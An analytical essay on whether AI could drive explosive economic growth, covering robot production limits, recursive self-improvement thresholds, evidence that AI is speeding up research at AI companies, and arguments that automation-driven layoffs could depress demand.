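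The small number of robots is a bigger problem. Factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, but most of those repeat fixed movements. The research firm Omdia estimates that companies shipped only about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. About 100 million Americans have jobs they cannot do from home. If each robot worked as fast as a person for four times as many hours a year, 25 million robots could replace those workers. The table shows when total production since 2025 would reach 25 million, ignoring robots that wear out.

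| Growth in yearly production | Total made by the end of 2030 | Year the total reaches 25 million |
|---|---|---|
| 45 percent a year (Ford's Model T, 1909 to 1923) | 240,000 | 2043 |
| Doubles every year | 820,000 | 2035 |
| Triples every year | 4.7 million | 2032 |

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue that once AI has automated all cognitive work, robots and factories could build a complete copy of themselves about once a year without human labour, even with today's manufacturing technology. Output would then double about every year, and faster as the technology improved.

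The world has enough raw materials for the first 25 million robots, which together would weigh about as much as a million cars. It makes around 90 million vehicles a year. At $50,000 each, the robots would cost $1.25 trillion, about 4 percent of one year's American GDP. But the makers of motors, precision gears, batteries and magnets would all have to expand at the same pace, because a robot needs all of these parts to work. Davidson and Hadshar's estimate also requires robots that can mine ore, build factories and repair one another, which is much more than assembling goods on a production line.

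Waymo's plan to go from 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months would mean doubling about every six months, faster than any rate in the table. Waymo can attempt this because carmakers already have factories and its software can already do the job. A robot maker still needs both the factories and the software. Even if McCluskey is right that robots will do general labour as well as a typical person by about 2030, yearly doubling would by then have produced only enough robots to replace about 3 percent of the Americans who cannot work from home.

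## AI research and whether AI can remove its own bottlenecks

AI companies can do nearly all of their research on computers, whereas a robot maker also needs factories. Much of that research is writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results, and AI already does a good part of it. If better AI speeds up the research, and the research produces better AI, progress could keep accelerating. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. In the extreme case, an intelligence explosion, progress keeps speeding up without limit. AI improved this way could also take over tasks in other fields, including those that hold back output.

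People who make this argument can accept that bottleneck tasks limit output. They only have to show that AI would take over those tasks fast enough.

### When the loop makes growth explode

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) work out how strong the feedback loop must be for growth to become explosive, meaning that its rate keeps rising. AI labour, the amount of work AI can do, equals software efficiency times chip performance per dollar times spending on chips. Research improves software and chips, and a larger economy can afford more chips. Growth becomes explosive if each doubling of AI labour leads to more than one further doubling.

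A simplified version of the condition gives the thresholds that Davidson and colleagues report. Let f be the share of people's tasks that AI takes over in each kind of work. Growth explodes if

1 × f in software research + 5 × f in hardware research + 0.5 × f in all other research + 1 × f in production > 1

Each number is how many further doublings would follow one doubling of AI labour if AI did all the work of that kind.

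- **Software research (1).** Doubling the research effort eventually makes AI software about twice as efficient.
- **Hardware research (5).** Chips have repaid research far better. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that the effort behind each doubling of chip density rose 18-fold from the early 1970s to 2014, which is about four doublings of effort for some twenty doublings of density.
- **All other research (0.5).** Doubling research effort raises TFP by about 25 percent, or a third of a doubling. The extra output leads to more investment, which brings the total to about half a doubling.
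- **Production (1).** If AI did every task in making goods and services, doubling AI labour and other capital would double output, which would pay for twice as many chips.

The table works through four cases.

| Tasks AI takes over | Software | Hardware | Other research | Production | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.3% of every kind | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 1.0 |
| 20% of hardware research only | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
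| All software research only | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| All software research, 5% of the rest | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 1.33 |

Automating just over 13 percent of work everywhere is therefore enough to pass the threshold, as is automating slightly more than 20 percent of hardware research alone. Fully automating software research only just reaches the threshold, and in that case Davidson and colleagues' simulation reaches a singularity, where output becomes infinite, within six years.

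In that case, the economy would grow far more slowly than AI labour. With 5 percent of production tasks automated, each doubling of AI labour raises output by about 3.5 percent, even after investment has caught up. AI labour would therefore have to grow about a million-fold to double GDP. If AI labour grew tenfold a year, that would take six years.

### Why sigma changes the answer

All of these thresholds assume a sigma of 1, as does Zeira's model, which greatly overpredicts past US growth. A lower sigma makes a large difference here too. At a sigma of 0.5, AI that did 5 percent of people's production tasks infinitely well would produce a one-time gain in output of about 3 percent, or 7 percent if workers and capital moved to the remaining tasks.

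I also doubt the 20 percent threshold for hardware. Engineers drew chip layouts by hand in the early 1970s, and software running on faster and faster chips has since taken over most of that work. Chips have helped design chips for decades without any explosion. Part of the high return to hardware research probably comes from this feedback loop, so adding AI's help may count some of the same gain twice.

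Davidson and colleagues also give a condition under which the loop works much as it would at a sigma of 1, even if sigma is below 1. Each 1 percent rise in AI labour relative to human labour must bring automation of (1 − sigma) percent of the tasks that people still do. This keeps people's share of the cost of research constant. More AI labour makes AI's tasks cheaper, which raises people's share, and automating more tasks lowers it by the same amount.

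The next table assumes that AI labour grows tenfold a year. The last column shows how long it would take, at the required speed, for the share of tasks done by people to fall from half to 1 percent.

| Sigma | Required yearly fall in people's share of tasks | Time from 50% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5-fold | 2.4 years |
| 0.5 | 3.2-fold | 3.4 years |
| 0.7 | 2-fold | 5.7 years |
| 0.9 | 1.3-fold | 17 years |

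A 3.2-fold fall means that machines take over 68 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over about 1.7 percent a year in the US economy after 1950, and the rate is only about 4 percent even in their fast simulation. The post-1950 rate was enough to keep capital's share of income fairly stable because the supply of machine work was also growing slowly. If AI labour grew explosively, automation would have to be faster to keep that share stable.

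AI research might automate 68 percent of its remaining tasks in a year, because one new model can take over many computer tasks at once. The whole economy is not expected to automate that fast.

### Is AI research automating fast enough?

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organization GovAI, tries to measure whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and chips. AI would have to take over the remaining human tasks quickly, which Tadepalli calls capability, and each chip would have to do more work on the tasks AI already does, which is efficiency.

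Gains in AI efficiency and capability cannot replace each other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people hold back research, as in the Baumol effect. Improving only capability spreads the same chips over more tasks, so each task gets less AI labour. With fixed chips, efficiency gains have the same role as population growth in older growth models.

Progress keeps accelerating if both of these ratios are above 1:

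capability return = speed at which people's share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − sigma) × growth in research effort)

efficiency return = growth in work per chip / growth in research effort

Growth rates here are yearly changes in the natural logarithm. Tadepalli measures research effort by the number of staff at leading AI companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, a growth rate of 0.86.

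Nobody has a full list of research tasks, so Tadepalli infers capability from the time horizon, METR's measure of the longest software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. According to Anthropic, its Claude Opus 3 model managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and its successors reached an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled every 131 days on average.

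Tadepalli then estimates how much work lies beyond each horizon. In METR's test suite, each doubling of the horizon covers about 60 percent of the remaining work. If tasks longer than 16 hours made up 20 percent of research work, tasks longer than 32 hours would make up 8 percent. Only 46 percent of the horizon's growth comes from better algorithms, with the rest from more computing power. On these estimates, better algorithms alone shrink people's share of tasks by a factor of about 3.2 a year.

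That happens to match the speed that Davidson and colleagues' condition requires at a sigma of 0.5. Tadepalli's test is easier to pass, because with fixed chips AI labour grows only 2.5-fold a year. At a sigma of 0.61, the capability return is 3.45, well above 1, and it would still be about 1.35 if sigma were zero.

This probably overstates how fast people are losing tasks to AI. METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that researchers can check, whereas much research work consists of choosing problems, which time horizons don't measure. If the 60 percent rule had already applied at a horizon of an hour and a half, the rise to 12 hours would have automated about 93 percent of the remaining research work in a year. That didn't happen at the AI companies, which kept hiring.

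### The uncertain gain from better software

The result for efficiency is much less clear. Tadepalli combines four estimates to get growth of 2.5-fold a year, or 0.92 in natural logs, which gives a return of 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. Central estimates from earlier studies of returns to software research range from about 0.8 to 4.

The four estimates differ widely. The cost of running models at a fixed score on a science test fell 3.2-fold a year, after adjustment for better chips. The computing power needed to train a model to a fixed standard fell 2.7-fold a year for language models and 2.5-fold for image recognition. The fourth estimate, from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, is about 1.1-fold a year, because it counts only improvements that help at any scale. That figure alone would give an efficiency return of about 0.1, while the highest would give 1.36. But companies can train a model for longer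 to make it cheaper to run, so falling prices partly reflect extra training that would not be possible with a fixed stock of chips.

Gundlach and colleagues found that most algorithmic gains are scale-dependent, meaning they appear only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a new design saves 10 percent in a small run but makes a large run four times as efficient. If computing power stopped growing, researchers would lose the gains that depend on ever larger runs.

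Davidson accepts that this weakens the case for an explosion but thinks the effect is small. AI companies probably measure progress every few months, and computing power grows little in that time, so most of the gains they record are available with the computing power they already have. A ten-year comparison includes far more growth in computing power. This is a reasonable defence of the companies' private figures, but the companies have not published them, and Davidson asks them to.

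Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations that varied all the inputs, and both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this share as a probability, because the input ranges reflect only the published evidence. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of the simulations. Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 2 percent for learning sigma. Sigma determines most forecasts for the whole economy, but it matters little here because the simulations assume very fast automation.

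An explosion that barely passes the threshold could take a very long time to look different from steady progress. In the long run of Tadepalli's model, a return of 1.07 means that a tenfold rise in cumulative research effort speeds up progress by only about 17 percent. With a return of 2, the same rise makes progress ten times as fast.

### Computing power for experiments

Tadepalli's model counts only the chips that run AI researchers. Those researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so even a million highly capable ones could end up waiting for computers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily thinking can replace experiments.

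If computing power is fixed and sigma is below 1, even unlimited thinking raises research effort only so far. Whitfill and Wu conclude that progress could then explode only if ideas became easier to find as AI improved. They consider this implausible because human researchers alone would then have been enough to cause an explosion. If sigma is above 1, an explosion needs only strong enough returns to research.

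Whitfill and Wu estimated sigma from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If the companies responded by buying far more computing power per researcher, computing power and researchers must be good substitutes. This approach gives a sigma of 2.58, which means that if pay doubled relative to the price of computing, a company would use about six times as much computing power per researcher.

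Their other approach measures computing power by the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest model. Although each calculation became cheaper, leading models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to pay. Companies kept running them anyway. The resulting estimate of sigma is −0.10. Theory rules out a negative sigma, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra thinking adds nothing without extra experiments.

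Neither estimate is reliable. They rest on only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio that a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption matters most for the experiments version, because under it the number of large experiments never changes. The estimates also cover a period before AI did much research, so they describe how companies combine people with computers.

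Which version is right depends on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones. If researchers can learn what they need from a test at a thousandth of full size, they can run a thousand times as many tests with the same chips. If that ratio stays fixed, Whitfill and Wu's conclusion doesn't change, but an AI that kept getting better at predicting large runs from small ones would relax the limit each time it improved. Better algorithms alone would not relax it, because they reduce the compute each experiment needs but also let companies train a more powerful leading model with the same chips, so the experiments have to grow with it.

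Evidence from the companies supports both sides. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. That is at most about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023. If training runs had grown at least fourfold a year, as Epoch AI estimated in 2024, they would have grown at least 64-fold in three years. According to backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, the figure includes the later stage of training by trial and error. A commenter there notes that Anthropic's most powerful models may have used more.

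Software can improve quickly without much larger training runs, as an intelligence explosion with a fixed supply of chips would require. But Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Companies find better algorithms by running experiments, and their total supply of chips was growing while their software improved.

Researchers at OpenAI seem to have more ideas than computing power to test them. In August 2026, security restrictions cut the computing power for experiments on OpenAI's Astra models by 59 percent in a week. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that researchers moved to experiments on other models, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop. Anthropic also has far more new ideas and projects than it can pursue. If researchers already lack chips, adding AI researchers without adding chips would speed up research less than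 proportionally.

### What AI does in research today

OpenAI now says it has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. Before June, agents ran for fewer hours than people worked. The median researcher by usage spent more than $600 a day on agents at list prices, or about $150,000 over a working year, and the top tenth spent more than $7,000 a day. Running time doesn't measure quality, since an agent can spend an hour on a bad idea, but the increase gives a rough test of Davidson and colleagues' condition. At a sigma of 0.5, a threefold rise in AI labour meets that condition only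 if AI also takes over about 43 percent of the remaining human tasks in the same ten weeks or so. OpenAI has published nothing that shows a change of that size.

The work that people still do is mostly judgement. OpenAI found that its agents' output grew in every category, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of it. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. But one internal team has stopped holding sessions to help researchers fix broken experiments, because agents now solve most of those problems. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

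Anthropic's tests show the same divide. In one, Claude has to make the training code for a small AI model run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. The task suits AI well because its goal and scoring are fixed in advance.

Anthropic also had a group of agents run a research project on whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to Anthropic's full-size models.

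Anthropic tested models' judgement by asking what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path. Another copy of Claude compared the answers with the researcher's choice. It rated the best model's answer better 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. But in 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 percent of the time. The results show that AI could already catch some serious errors, but not that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's staff, because the 129 moments were selected for researchers' mistakes.

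Anthropic argues that judgement may matter less than people think, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If AI did all of this work and people only chose the direction, each researcher could steer much more of it. In the bottleneck framework, people would have fewer tasks left, but computing power would still be scarce.

Outsiders can check little of this. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they divide their computing power, how much of their research AI does and how well people oversee it. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic sorted its research into 378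 kinds of task and rated how far AI had automated each, but published only the totals.

### Has AI progress sped up?

The best outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on models, staffing and computing power. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training computing power does not explain the change. METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

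The main measure is an index of benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 until then, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyze the scores give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers also have to trust METR on much of its reasoning.

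If progress doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.8. That is well below Anthropic's eightfold rise in code and its researchers' guess of a fourfold rise in output. Software releases similarly rose far less than lines of code.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of sigma between thinking and computing power. If the two have equal weight and AI multiplied researchers' thinking by four, a 1.8-fold gain implies a sigma of about 0.7. If AI multiplied it by 2.8, which is Kwa's estimate for Anthropic's total output, sigma would have to be about 2.6. If AI only doubled it, no value of sigma would produce a 1.8-fold gain. The evidence from inside the leading companies therefore cannot yet settle the question Whitfill and Wu left open, because nobody has measured well how much AI multiplies researchers' thinking.

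METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the early-warning threshold by mid-July. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained pace before AI helped much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, goes further and concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has already met it.

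Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. With compounding, if one advance takes six months and each later one takes 20 percent less time than the one before, all future advances fit into 30 months.

But we would also expect the pace to double if AI had taken over the easy half of research and the rest were now limiting progress. Tadepalli's model distinguishes a temporary speedup from a self-sustaining acceleration, but both begin the same way. They should be easier to tell apart from the pace in 2027. If AI does more of the research and the pace stays near twice the old one, bottlenecks are still limiting progress. If the pace reaches three or four times the old one without a matching rise in computing power, they probably are not.

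### From better AI to more output

A software explosion would make AI far more capable, but AI that works only on computers would still depend on physical work. Without better robots, the most defensible estimate is that AI would raise output to 1.5 to 3 times today's level. Faster research would not raise that range much, though it could bring the gain sooner. Tripling output would take growth of 7.6 percent a year over 15 years or 25 percent a year over five. Doing it in five years would also require companies to reorganize much faster than they did for electric motors or computers.

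To go beyond that range, the loop has to speed up work on robots, chips and factories. Better AI would help a good deal with design and could improve the software of existing robots. But a new chip factory takes several years to build, and a finished one needs about three months to make a batch of advanced chips. Hardware research, which has the highest return in Davidson and colleagues' condition, is also the part of the loop where each round takes longest.

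## Mass layoffs and who would buy the output

A company builds a robot factory or a data centre only if it expects to sell the output. Critics of the growth forecasts argue that when machines replace workers, people lose the wages that would pay for that output.

The software entrepreneur Martin Ford made this argument in *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009) and *Rise of the Robots* (2015). People who depend on wages, he wrote, "are the same individuals who buy the products produced." The argument reached a far larger audience in February 2026, when the investment firm Citrini Research published *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), a fictional memo dated June 2028. In the memo, unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and American share prices have fallen 38 percent from their peak. Citrini Research called it a scenario, not a prediction, but Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know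 What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) partly blamed it for that week's fall in the stock market.

The argument has four steps:

1. Firms replace workers with AI because it costs less.
2. The workers cannot find other jobs that pay as well, so they spend less.
3. The money that used to pay wages goes to the owners of firms and computers, who spend a smaller part of it.
4. Firms sell less, cut costs by replacing more workers, and the cycle starts again.

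Citrini Research describes this as a loop with "no natural brake". The first step is ordinary business. The second step matches what happened to many workers in past waves of layoffs, whose earnings stayed low for years. Most of the dispute is about the last two steps.

### Where the wages go

In the memo, a typical company cuts its spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million a year and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its staff lose $30 million. Half of that goes to AI suppliers, who pay for chips, electricity and their own staff. The other half becomes profit for the company's owners or lower prices for its customers.

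The memo calls the result "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates. That cannot last, because every dollar of output is also a dollar of someone's income, and the accounts count it as someone's spending. Unsold goods count as investment by the firm that made them, but a firm with full warehouses soon stops producing. *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, the trading firm Citadel Securities' reply to the memo, points out that if output rises, consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too.

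This rules out Ghost GDP but not a slump, because the national accounts also balance in a depression, at a lower level of output. Citadel Securities accepts that the economy could shrink if labour income fell and nothing else made up for it.

The economist Brian Albrecht says in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that falling prices slow the loop, because people buy more of a product when AI makes it cheaper. This works well for one product but less well when wages and prices fall together, because debts stay the same. A family that owes $2,000 a month on its mortgage still owes $2,000 after its income and grocery bill have both dropped by a tenth.

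### Filling the gap

Suppose 100 units of yearly income move from workers, who spend 95 percent of what they earn, to owners, who spend 40 percent. Workers spend 95 less and owners spend 40 more, so total spending falls by 55. The table shows how large each remedy would have to be to close that gap by itself.

| Remedy | Amount needed each year |
|---|---|
| Firms invest more | 55 |
| Government borrows from owners and buys goods and services | 55 |
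| Owners lend abroad, and foreigners spend the money on the country's exports | 55 |
| Owners lend to workers, who spend 95 percent of it | 58 |
| Government borrows from owners and pays workers | 58 |
| Government taxes owners and pays workers | 100 |

The tax has to be larger than 58 because owners cut their spending by 40 for every 100 they pay. If they paid it entirely out of savings, 58 would be enough. Lending workers 58 a year cannot go on for long, since after ten years they would owe 580, and interest at 5 percent would send 29 a year back to the owners. Selling abroad can make up the shortfall for a single country, but not for the world as a whole.

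Labour's share of income has fallen in the past by about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year, according to *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026). At that pace, and with the spending rates in the example, the spending gap widens by at most 0.1 percent of GDP a year, which is easy to fill. In Citrini Research's scenario, labour's share drops from 56 to 46 percent in four years, which opens a gap of 5.5 percent of GDP, or about $1.8 trillion a year.

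Investment in AI already fills some of any gap in demand left by layoffs. In February 2026, Citadel Securities put that investment at $650 billion, or 2 percent of GDP. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, reported that the largest American technology firms' capital investment first exceeded their earnings from operations in the third quarter of 2025. Such firms have to draw on their reserves or on other people's savings. Some of the money buys imported chips, which supports demand in Taiwan more than in the United States.

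In Citrini Research's memo, the big data-centre companies spend $600 billion to $800 billion a year by the time AI has taken over much of office work, barely more than in early 2026. The memo's gap in demand persists largely because investment hardly grows. Building 25 million robots to replace on-site workers would cost about $1.25 trillion, enough to fill most of the gap for one year.

### Could AI shrink the economy?

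One of Moll and Imas's five conditions for double-digit growth is that someone buys the output and firms invest to produce it. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas asks what would happen if that condition failed badly. He starts with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. Once machines do all the fishing and picking, the workers earn nothing. Each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day, so the island produces 200 items even though its machines could make 10,000.

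In Imas's model, firms produce only what people buy:

output = baseline spending / (1 − the part of each extra dollar that people spend)

In a simple example, workers at first receive 60 percent of income and spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners spend 20 cents, for an average of 62 cents. Baseline spending, which doesn't depend on income, is 38, so output is 38/(1 − 0.62) = 100. AI then cuts labour's share of income to 5 percent and prices by 30 percent, but baseline spending rises only to 40 because people already have most of what they want. The average falls to 23.5 cents and output to 40/(1 − 0.235), or about 52.

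The 48 percent fall in output depends on two assumptions. The first is that people buy very little more when goods get cheaper. If baseline spending had doubled to about 76, output would not have fallen. The second is that the owners' savings disappear. Imas then adds investment, which starts at 15 percent of output and would have to rise above 50 percent to keep output at 100. If firms invest only enough to serve their current customers, output drops to about 37.

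Investing half of GDP would be extraordinary, since even China has invested only a little over 40 percent for about two decades. But explosive growth needs investment on that scale. The more of their income people invest, the less each robot has to produce for growth to reach 30 percent a year. The savings that cause a collapse in Imas's example could instead pay for the robots needed for explosive growth. The outcome depends on whether firms expect new machines to earn a profit.

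Imas concludes that AI will probably not make growth negative. Labour's share is likely to fall gradually, because people will keep some tasks for a long time. Wealthy owners may find new things to buy, as people did after light became cheap. Governments would also act before output halved. But he expects weak demand to push growth towards the lower end of current forecasts.

Imas's preferred remedy is a public wealth fund that owns shares and pays dividends to every citizen, like Alaska's Permanent Fund. In the example of 100, the gap would shrink from 55 to 27.5 if workers owned half of the assets that gained. Imas would forbid people to sell their stakes, so that people who lost their wages would still own capital.

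### When interest rates cannot fall enough

Extra saving normally lowers interest rates, which encourages firms to invest and households to borrow. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) has the fullest model of how this can fail. In the model, workers spend everything they earn, and owners value wealth for its own sake. The elasticity of substitution between tasks (sigma) is 1, so capital's share of income equals f, the share of tasks that machines do.

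In their main example f rises from 40 to 43 percent, which lets the economy produce 10 percent more. The central bank keeps the interest rate, adjusted for inflation, where it was. Owners' consumption and investment together then stay at 40, and workers spend the 57 percent of output that they now earn. Output therefore has to satisfy

output = 0.57 × output + 40

which gives 93. The economy could make 110 but makes 93, and workers' income falls by 12 percent. Fornaro and Wolf call this a paradox of productivity, since each firm automates to raise its profits and together they can reduce everyone's sales.

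If the central bank lowers interest rates enough to keep everyone employed, the same automation eventually raises output by 10 percent. Workers end up with 62.7 instead of 60, a smaller share of a larger total, though their spending drops in the first years.

Two things can make it hard for a central bank to maintain full employment. At first, automation reduces firms' need for workers, so full employment requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut nominal wages, so prices have to rise instead, and the central bank must choose between inflation and unemployment. Later, full employment may require an interest rate below zero, but central banks can't cut rates far below zero because people would hold cash instead.

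In the model, that rate rises while firms build the new machines and falls below its old level once they finish. The danger comes after the investment boom, so a strong economy during the boom is weak evidence against the argument.

American data fit the link between wages and interest rates only loosely. Liberty Street Economics' *The R*–Labor Share Nexus* (2026) shows that labour's share of income and the interest rate that keeps the economy in balance have both fallen over the past 25 years. But in that analysis, the forces that lower interest rates also lower labour's share, so the two could fall together even if lower wages had no effect on interest rates.

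Fornaro and Wolf do not predict a slump. They recommend employment subsidies funded by a tax on owners, which would make workers cheaper to hire and give them more to spend. They also note that if AI raises long-run growth, it might increase demand right away, because owners who expect a richer future invest and consume more. So the risk of a slump is greatest for AI that replaces many workers and does little else to raise productivity.

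Interest rate cuts also raise demand only if lenders are willing to lend. Americans owe about $13 trillion on their homes, and lenders assumed that borrowers' incomes would stay roughly the same. In Citrini Research's memo, well-paid office workers lose that income, house prices fall in San Francisco and Seattle, and banks lend less just as demand weakens. Tax revenue falls too, because most federal revenue comes from wages and salaries. But a government can borrow cheaply when savers have few other places to put their money, so political disagreement would be more likely than a lack of funds to prevent a rescue.

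### Layoffs that pay for each firm and hurt them all

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why managers would continue layoffs even if they could see a slump coming. Suppose seven firms sell to the same customers, a worker costs $100 and AI does the same work for $30. Laid-off workers recover 30 percent of their pay elsewhere, and workers spend half their income on these firms' products. Each layoff then saves the firm $70 and reduces the seven firms' combined sales by $35. The firm that made the layoff loses only $5 of those sales, and its rivals lose the rest.

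Each additional task is harder to automate, so no firm automates everything. With the paper's settings, each firm automates 65 percent of its tasks, although all seven would earn more if they stopped at 35 percent. The result is worse when AI saves less money. If AI costs $80, a layoff saves the firm $20, which is more than its own $5 loss, but the seven firms together lose $15. At that price, each firm still gains by automating, even though all of them would be better off if none did.

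An agreement to hold back would fail for the same reason. Neither a tax on profits nor a universal basic income would help, because the tax takes the same fraction whether or not a firm automates, and the basic income adds the same amount to sales in both cases. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on each automated task. In the first example, the tax would be $30, the loss a firm imposes on its rivals.

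The incentive is real, but the model is weak evidence for an economy-wide collapse. Its firms produce the same amount whether people or AI do the work, and they sell all of it, so weak demand lowers prices and profits but not output. The model also leaves out spending that would occur in a real economy. The $80 that a firm pays for AI goes to suppliers who buy nothing from the model's seven firms. If the suppliers spent half of it there, as workers do, sales would rise by $40, more than the $35 lost.

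In one extension, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do allow owners to spend some of their profits. In the $30 example, the problem disappears if owners spend half their profits on the firms' products. They argue that including more industries would make matters worse, because layoffs in one would reduce sales in all the others. That is true, but the money spent on AI would also become income in some of those industries.

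### Machines as customers

Citrini Research says that machines spend nothing on consumer goods, but their owners do buy chips, power, buildings and more machines. The electricity an AI system uses to write a report is an input, so GDP includes it only through the price of the report, whereas a new data centre or robot counts as investment and adds to GDP directly. If firms bought robots to build more robots, GDP would rise even without extra consumer spending.

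In 1905 the economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky argued that an economy could keep growing even if machines replaced every worker but one. Using modern growth theory, Trammell and Korinek find that if machines could do all production, including making more machines, growth would rise dramatically while labour's share of income fell.

An economy with output of 100 that consumes 45 and invests 55 would have about 250 of capital at today's ratio of capital to output. About 12.5 of that wears out each year, so investing 55 makes capital grow by 17 percent. If machines do every task, output also grows by 17 percent, and the next round of investment earns the same return as the last. If machines do only 40 percent of tasks and sigma is 1, doubling the machines raises output by 32 percent, and the yearly return on a dollar of capital, before wear and tear, drops from 16 cents to less than 11. With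 a lower sigma, the return falls faster and firms soon stop buying machines.

Bottleneck tasks therefore limit demand from machines as well as their output. That demand could replace lost consumer spending for decades if machines could do nearly everything, but perhaps for only a few years if they took over office work and left the rest to people. The office-work case is also the one in which a wave of layoffs would come without an explosion in output.

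AI agents might one day have their own money and goals. If an agent then spent money on curing cancer, it would add to demand just as a billionaire does by building rockets or buying yachts. At present, agents spend their owners' money. A company whose agents kept buying things that earned no profit would soon lose its investors, unless the owners wanted the projects for their own sake. In an economy that relied on agents' spending, GDP per person could grow quickly while most people consumed no more than before.

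### A slump or a lasting limit

American output fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933, but had passed its 1929 level by 1937. If such a slump interrupted AI-driven growth and then ended, output would eventually reach the level the technology allowed. If Fornaro and Wolf's 7 percent loss of output became permanent, an economy that would have doubled in 15 years would grow by 4.2 percent a year over that period instead of 4.7. In their model, the slump lasts only because the central bank never responds or cannot cut interest rates any further. Japan's central bank kept its rate near zero for most of 1999 to 2024, and output per person still rose, though slowly.

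Over longer periods, though, saving raises output because it pays for machines. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models an economy in which labour's share of income settles at about 40 percent if no new human tasks appear, and at about 60 percent if enough do. Moving income back to workers slightly reduces output in this model, because workers save less than owners.

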